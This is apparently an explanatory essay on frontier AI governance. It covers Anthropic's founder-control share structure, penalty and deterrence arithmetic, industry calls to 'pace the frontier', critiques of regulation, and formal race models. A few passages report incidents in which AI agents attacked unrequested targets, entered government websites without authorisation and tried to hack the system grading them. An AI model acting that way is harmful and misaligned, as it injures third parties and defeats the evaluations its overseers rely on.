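loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the arrangement shortly before the offering. The trust elected four of the seven directors, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus kept the trust's majority but added the founders' 50.1% of most other votes, through a single Class F share that their jointly owned company holds. The share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders had never had extra votes before, and the purpose was to insulate them from outside shareholders.

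| Decision | Before the offering | Under the October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Electing most directors | The trust | The trust |
| Electing the other directors | Common stockholders and preferred investors | In practice, the founders |
| Most other stockholder votes | Stockholders, with no extra votes for founders | In practice, the founders |
| Overriding the trust | Large supermajorities of stockholders | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

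*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) shows how far control of Anthropic has separated from ownership. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity but would keep their votes. Strategic partners Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no vote. Public investors who dislike a costly safety decision can therefore sell their shares, but they generally can't vote it down.

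The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among ordinary Class A shares, which could leave a safety decision to the investors the structure was meant to keep out. The Class F share also disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

### Can insiders police themselves?

Anthropic writes its own safety framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the thresholds. It has issued nine versions of the framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider Anthropic's commitments broken, and asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

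Anthropic replies that nobody can write good rules for abilities that don't exist yet. In 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished some tests three days late because its staff were improving them, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). This may have been sensible, but the company that missed the deadline also judged the lapse harmless and set the new interval, and outsiders had to trust its account.

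Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. These reviews and embedded evaluators make a bad judgement easier to expose, although the company still decides what to release. Anthropic writes that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be to have third parties govern all the relevant developers.

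Founder control protects safety only while the founders want it to. The votes that let them reject investors' demands would also let them cut safety spending. Defenders of founder control can point out that outside shareholders would probably care more about returns, and that the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. But each founder would still keep about 48 million shares, and a founder can want to win the race for reasons other than money.

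The trust is supposed to guard against this, but critics doubted its power before the offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently override it on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had explained that the trust was an experiment and that it needed a way to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks that under the new structure the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Only one of those five, Neil Buddy Shah, a health-charity executive, was still a trustee in October 2026, alongside a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist.

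Even founders who put safety first control only their own company. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that, because AI was speeding up its own development, investing in safety was no longer enough and developers also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Within days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some rival companies had joined Amodei's call. Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits, and did not offer to slow down alone. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

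## The view that rules binding every developer can offset the pressure

A developer that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, but a rule that slows every developer prevents that loss. People who hold this view agree with Hendrycks that companies can't withstand competitive pressure on their own, but they don't think competition has to end. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, which have to run both on time and safely.

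### The table with a fine

With the 2-point fine for cutting corners, the payoffs in the earlier table of two developers become:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

With the fine, A prefers careful work even if it doesn't trust B or care about safety, so the probability *p* in Askell and colleagues' formula no longer affects its choice. Both developers are careful, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 3 points instead of the 2 it got in the race. A purely selfish company could therefore support the fine.

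All this assumes that the authority catches everyone who cuts corners. If it catches only one in four, the average fine is half a point. Against a careful rival, A then gets 3.5 points by cutting corners and 3 by being careful, so the race resumes.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, *q* the chance that the authority detects it, and *F* the penalty. The developer gains *G* for certain and loses *F* with probability *q*, so on average it ends up with *G* − *qF*. The penalty deters it only if

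*qF* ≥ *G*

In words, the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain from cutting the corner.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $40 million by skipping a round of tests and launching early, and the authority would detect this 25% of the time. To remove the incentive, the penalty must be at least $40 million ÷ 0.25, or $160 million. A $100 million fine would cost the developer only $25 million on average, leaving it $15 million ahead. The $160 million includes everything the developer loses when it gets caught, so if it would also lose $60 million in business from customers leaving, a $100 million fine is enough.

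Better detection allows smaller penalties. An $80 million penalty would be enough if inspectors caught half of all violations, but it would have to be $800 million if they caught one in twenty. Violations are likely to be hard to detect in AI, because a skipped test leaves little trace outside the company.

The gain in this example is also small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, a rate that brings in $40 million in roughly five hours. If launching early were worth $1 billion and the chance of detection were 25%, the penalty would have to be $4 billion to offset the gain. Even that might not deter a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch and who expects to have left before the fine is imposed.

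### When the harm is larger than the company

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering skipping a test, which would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would skip the test for any gain above that, and higher court-ordered damages wouldn't change that.

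Fining developers for skipping the test, whether or not anything goes wrong, avoids part of this problem because the fine can be much smaller than the damage. But inspectors may discover the violation only after a disaster. This is the main argument for requiring approval before release, so that a developer cannot sell a model until an outside body has examined it.

Requiring approval also makes violations easier to detect, because a developer can hide a careless test but can hardly sell an unapproved model to the public in secret. When detection is almost certain, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from a violation is enough to deter it. The difficulty is then for examiners to recognise which models are dangerous.

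Some of the danger arises before release. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's safety tests turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this. Amodei therefore proposes legislation that would block developers from training, as well as deploying, models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

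### What each instrument changes

Governments have several ways to bind every developer, and these act on different parts of the calculation.

| Instrument | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Customers, staff and courts can see more of a developer's safety work and respond to it | The developer writes the account |
| Audit | The chance of detection rises | The auditor may have no power to stop a release |
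| Licensing | The developer earns nothing from a model until it passes | The tests may miss the danger, or take too long |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm after it happens | Payment stops at what the developer owns |
| Limit on speed or computing power | Rushing brings a smaller gain | The limit can hold back safety work too |

Because the condition multiplies detection by the penalty, strengthening one can't help if the other is zero. An auditor who finds every fault deters nobody if the developer loses nothing by being found out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes this point in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults, and warns that without these an evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

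An inspector can check limits on speed or computing power by measuring time or machines, which is easier than deciding whether a model is safe. For example, Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build better ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The same simplicity means these limits also restrict computing power used for safety. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a developer under a tight cap might cut monitoring first. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar effect that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found in a mathematical model of the race. When there are few competitors, giving them more resources can make the outcome safer, because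 they can put more into safety as well as speed. Waiting periods avoid this problem, since a developer can use its computers for safety work while it waits.

### Who is asking for common rules

Several people who run frontier developers hold some version of this view. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulator, but it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

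Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026) summarises their concerns. Hassabis wants the industry to fund the body, and they fear it would then write standards that suit the industry. They also point out that testing frontier models, unlike inspecting brokers, would uncover secrets valuable to intelligence agencies. They propose separating the writing of standards from the running of tests, and supervising developers continuously rather than certifying a model once.

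The calls for a slower pace peaked on Saturday, September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

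Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He doesn't mean a halt to training. His reasons for pacing include the growing role of AI in building AI and the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

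His plan ends with agreements between rival governments, which he ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have each country test its models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this last agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

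Amodei's argument implies that, until such agreements exist, a purely American rule can delay AI development only for a limited time. He wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he would use any delay where AI is advancing fastest.

Some concrete requests followed within days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its work with the other two companies. Those talks had started with Hassabis's July proposal, though. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Altman wanted federal safety standards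 too, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would do the testing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

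### Had anyone slowed down by December?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work, by weeks rather than years. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. It then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

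Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to guard the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had forced the decision. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

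These delays count against the claim that a developer in a close race can never slow down alone. Investors didn't immediately punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news could have moved them.

But in November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were still improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks used to.

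Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary one. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its machines to the next stage of work. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Some readers had similar doubts about OpenAI in August and wondered whether developers would start blaming safety concerns when training runs went badly. A common rule with inspectors would help settle such questions.

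Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The period lasts 14 days, but Amodei calls it an experimental first step, so the company may extend it. He wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Anthropic's support for a longer wait when its rivals must wait too largely fits the prediction in the table.

### Are they trying to shut out rivals?

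Companies that ask for regulation may want it to hurt their competitors. Suppose a law requires $50 million of testing for every new model. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million a year. The law could make models safer and still protect the companies that are already ahead.

On September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A refusal wouldn't prove this, because a company that sincerely wanted a common rule might also refuse to go first.

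In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) objects instead to letting developers write the rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and he considers an unregulated race for market share likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection doesn't weaken the case for having rules.

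The University of Chicago's account of the race model offers another reason for companies to ask for regulation. A developer suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may keep racing even when it expects the race to do more harm than good. Such a company would have a selfish reason to welcome a rule that held every developer back, even if it didn't want to drive competitors out of the market. This could explain why executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology.

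Both motives can be present at once, so the content of a proposal is more informative than the sincerity of the person making it. A rule that applies only to models above a high capability threshold spares most start-ups, while a flat fee on every developer does not. Letting states go further than federal law, as Amodei wants, would expose Anthropic to stricter rules, which a company seeking only light regulation would avoid. But strict rules can also keep newcomers out, and in the race model fewer competitors make the race safer, so a government that wanted both safety and open competition would have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

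## The view that regulation will fail or do harm

A fine for cutting corners works only if the authority can recognise careless work and punishes everyone who does it. Critics of AI regulation doubt that real governments can manage this, and some fear what else a government might do with the power.

### Doubting the danger and doubting the remedy

Some critics think the warnings exaggerate the danger. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build an AI too capable to control, and that nobody knows whether such a machine is possible. If he is right, a law against losing control of one would impose costs without preventing any harm. But he thinks the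 attempt to build it can do harm, so his argument doesn't rule out other regulation. President Trump went further, answering calls for guardrails by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

Other critics accept that much of the danger is real but doubt that regulation is the remedy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions speculative, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They take misuse more seriously. In *Do AI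 Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the same institute, they accept that AI can help with cyberattacks but still argue that restricting the models is the wrong response.

### Rules that come late or miss the harm

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and they change them faster than regulators can write rules. If an agency needs 18 months to write a rule and developers replace their models every four months, the rule will cover models that are at least four generations old by the time it is finished. Even Anthropic, which builds the models its safety framework covers, has had to rewrite that framework repeatedly.

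Narayanan and Kapoor add that whether an ability is harmful often depends on how someone uses it. In a phishing attack, a criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write that person a friendly email. Each request is harmless on its own, and only the criminal's software connects them. An examiner who tested the model before release would find that it writes persuasive emails, which honest customers also want. Laws can also draw the wrong boundaries. A law that labels all insurance software high-risk would cover both a program that rejects claims and one that merely reads scanned forms.

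This is a good argument against detailed rules for particular products. It has less force against a duty to report accidents or admit outside evaluators, which needn't change with every new model. Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulation can speed up the use of a technology. They say the US aviation regulator's 2016 drone rules did this, because companies finally knew what was legal.

### How an industry acquires its regulator

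The economist George Stigler made the classic argument about capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which is that an industry usually "acquires" its regulation and officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He argued that an industry gains more from a rule that keeps newcomers out than from a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who want a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main American routes, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Thousands of truckers applied for federal licences every year, yet the number of licensed carriers fell while the freight they hauled grew.

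The public tolerates this because the losses are spread thinly. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per person. Hardly anyone will campaign over $25, but a few oil companies with billions at stake will. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. Consumers and producers both face a collective action problem, but a small group of producers solves it more easily. Frontier AI has only a few producers, so the theory predicts that they will be very good at lobbying.

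Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short, and he found them. Limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better, though a government that cared only about protecting its roads would also set looser limits where roads were better. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This suggests that railways influenced the rules, but it doesn't show that they controlled the regulators. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler himself noted that politics can favour small firms. The smallest oil refineries received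 import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest.

The effect of regulatory capture on AI safety depends on which favour the industry obtains. The airlines won protection from new rivals, which left passengers with fewer choices but did not in itself make flying more dangerous. A captured AI regulator could shut out start-ups and still make the remaining developers work carefully. If developers obtained lax inspections instead, they would be less likely to be caught cutting corners and would again gain from doing so.

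People who want regulation also fear regulatory capture. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI are promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He would presumably profit from one, so his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

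### Costs that only large firms can bear

Regulation can also entrench large companies even when the regulator is honest, because fixed costs such as testing weigh most on small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 as an example. The reforms were meant to make banks safer, but complying with them was so expensive that many smaller banks left the market. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views the article describes, thinks rules can improve safety overall and still reduce competition.

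Narayanan and Kapoor think that reducing competition also makes society less safe, because many products would then depend on the same few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Suppose every hospital used the same AI model, which had a 5% chance of a serious fault each year. If the hospitals instead used five such models with independent faults, the chance that some hospitals had trouble would rise to about 23%, but the chance that all of them did would fall from 5% to about 3 in 10 million. The benefit is smaller if rival models share weaknesses, as they may well do.

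Competition among suppliers protects against one kind of failure but intensifies the race that causes others. Exempting less capable models from regulation would preserve some variety.

### Losing the lead to China

The Trump administration's main objection is that domestic rules would help foreign rivals. At the United Nations on September 22, 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised that America would keep leading, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted him as saying "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes unfettered development as his way to outpace China and support an economy that increasingly depends on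 AI.

It is unclear how far he would take this. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that America opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". That wording could allow strong American laws, which the first version rejects. His administration does use licensing when it expects the rules to hurt China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres in five other countries.

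A country that leads "by a lot" can also delay somewhat and still stay ahead, so a large lead is a reason to use some of it on safety. A serious accident could also set a country back more than a delay of a few months would. RAND compares national competition in AI to a pentathlon in which managing large-scale risks is one of the five events, because the value of AI depends on the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse.

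Narayanan and Kapoor don't share the administration's view of the race. They argue that a country with lax rules will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering standards. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations. They left cyberattacks out of this argument because they were discussing accidents, but in the summer of 2026 some accidents were cyberattacks. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to attacks on government websites in Australia as well as the United States. When accidents cross borders like this, one country's lax rules can harm other countries.

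The administration offers self-regulation instead of regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Outside evaluators could make careless work easier to detect, but companies would not be fined for breaking a moral obligation.

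### Licences as a source of power

Kapoor and Narayanan group licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models together as *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They expect this approach to need ever harsher enforcement. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI models are widely known and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. A government determined to contain that ability would have to restrict open-weight models, then require approval for each new release, and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of licensing to say in advance how far they would go.

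They also worry about how officials would use such powers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. A government that also licensed models could have threatened to keep Anthropic's off the market.

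Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed compulsory backdoors. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This shows that officials can badly underestimate a technology's benefits. But a government that wrongly permitted encryption could have changed its mind later, and that may not be possible after it permits an AI that helps someone start a pandemic.

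Kapoor and Narayanan do support some rules. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and researchers who expect AI to transform the world within a decade jointly support compulsory transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. These measures bind every developer but don't let an official decide who may build a model.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

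Many critics would rather have courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer can then choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and no official has to predict which models are dangerous. Liability suits harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. It deters much less when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns, and it also works badly when the harm is spread across many people. If AI-written scams cost 10,000 people $500 each, the total is $5 million, but no single victim has much reason to sue, and few could prove which model wrote the message.

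Insurance could help by making developers pay each year for a distant risk. An insurer will charge careless developers more and may inspect developers before covering them. But to set the price, it needs to know how often accidents happen. Narayanan and Kapoor note that car insurers can learn this from past crashes, while AI catastrophes have no comparable record. They use the point to criticise governments that base policy on guessed probabilities, but insurers have the same problem. A fair yearly premium for a $1 billion loss is $100,000 if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 100.

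Insurers could learn to price common failures sooner. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Records of these incidents would be valuable to insurers, but companies may not share them unless a law requires it.

A failure hurts a company's reputation only if customers can see that the company caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and if it was, its maker suffers at once. Researchers still argue about how much harm social media does, so companies have had less reason to prevent it. AI will probably include both kinds of product. Anthropic quarreled publicly with the Defense Department, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But OpenAI announced its own deal with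 the military within hours of the department's decision.

### Defences where people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, since attackers can find another model if one refuses to help. Email filters and secure browsers stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which also hinders terrorists who don't use AI.

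Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites before defences improved. A society can recover from a website failure, but trial and error would be a poor way to learn about engineered diseases.

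Another gap is that safeguards among customers couldn't have helped in the accidents of 2026, which happened before release. Better security at the attacked websites might have helped, which partly supports the case for resilience. But the victims had no say in the experiments, and the developers could have prevented the attacks at the source.

Resilience also needs money and coordination. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often can't afford good security, and Kapoor and Narayanan want government to help them. They acknowledge that the US government has done little so far and is bad at the cooperation this requires. Their alternative therefore depends on a government whose competence other critics doubt, although a failed grant programme does less damage than a badly run licensing system.

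### The cost of waiting

Regulation can also do harm by delaying useful products. Suppose a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a year and a safety review delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 500 deaths. The review would prevent as many deaths on average if it removed a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 50,000 people, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 5 million. Regulators may give too little weight to deaths from delay, because the public will blame regulators for a disaster but can't identify the people a delayed product would have saved.

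Delay can even weaken defences. A model that finds software flaws helps hospitals repair their systems, but if the law delays its release, hospitals have to wait while determined attackers may still train their own. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare. They also think nobody knows the relevant probabilities well enough to base policy on them. That makes it hard to prove whether a review does more good than harm.

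### What evidence would change their minds

In the Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also makes an exception for a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In September he added that a fully automated loop of this kind could end human control. He thinks regulating such a loop would be better than setting limits based on computing power, a position close to Amodei's proposed speed limit.

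Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trail the frontier by only months, will test the case for resilience. If attacks cause no more damage as these models spread, supporters of licensing will have less reason to restrict them. If damage rises sharply despite better defences, Narayanan and Kapoor will have reason to reconsider.

Critics who fear regulatory capture should worry less if an AI regulator blocks a model from one of the largest developers while approving models from newcomers. The administration's argument would gain support if safety rules shortened America's lead by more than the months the rules took. And if insurers began charging careful developers much less than careless ones, without a law requiring either to buy insurance, supporters of common rules would have to concede that the market can do part of the regulator's work.

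## What race models and experiments show about speed and safety

The earlier table of two developers used invented payoffs and included only two choices, being careful or cutting corners. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the race in which developers also choose how fast to go, respond to one another and share the damage from a catastrophe. Some race models give opposite results because they start from different assumptions. Researchers have also had people and language models play a simplified race to see how they behave.

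### Teams, stakes and information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a care level of 0.7 leaves everyone facing a 30% chance of disaster.

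Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, not even its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, each team's care is

*s* = *m* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *m* is the range over which their skills vary. The stakes, *e*, are 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

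If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. A team benefits from its own care only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. Teams take more care when the stakes are lower. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full care. Teams also take more care when skill varies more, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

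Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Suppose *e* is 1 and two teams know exactly how skilled they both are. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions, and the leader can take only as much care as its lead in skill allows. That lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows how skilled either is. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

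The stakes of a race would fall if the winner had to share its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends an earlier race model by letting companies promise to do so. It finds conditions under which companies would choose to make this promise and would then take full care. It also finds that they would usually still want to make it after learning more about their rivals.

### Three developers and a shared danger

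*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which makes AI models stronger) and safety research. At full speed, a developer gives 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety, and the race takes 18 months.

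A catastrophe at any one of the three developers wipes out all of them. Some of the danger comes from using a powerful AI model, and the rest from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and its lessons carry over to later models. A year of it at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down therefore gives developers time to learn, but also means spending longer with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of learning outweighs the risk of longer exposure. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them.

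Developers go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader, and each developer considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all three.

Gan measures these forces by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, the answer is 0.25%, which is simply the cost of waiting a month for the gains. A racing developer demands

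*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

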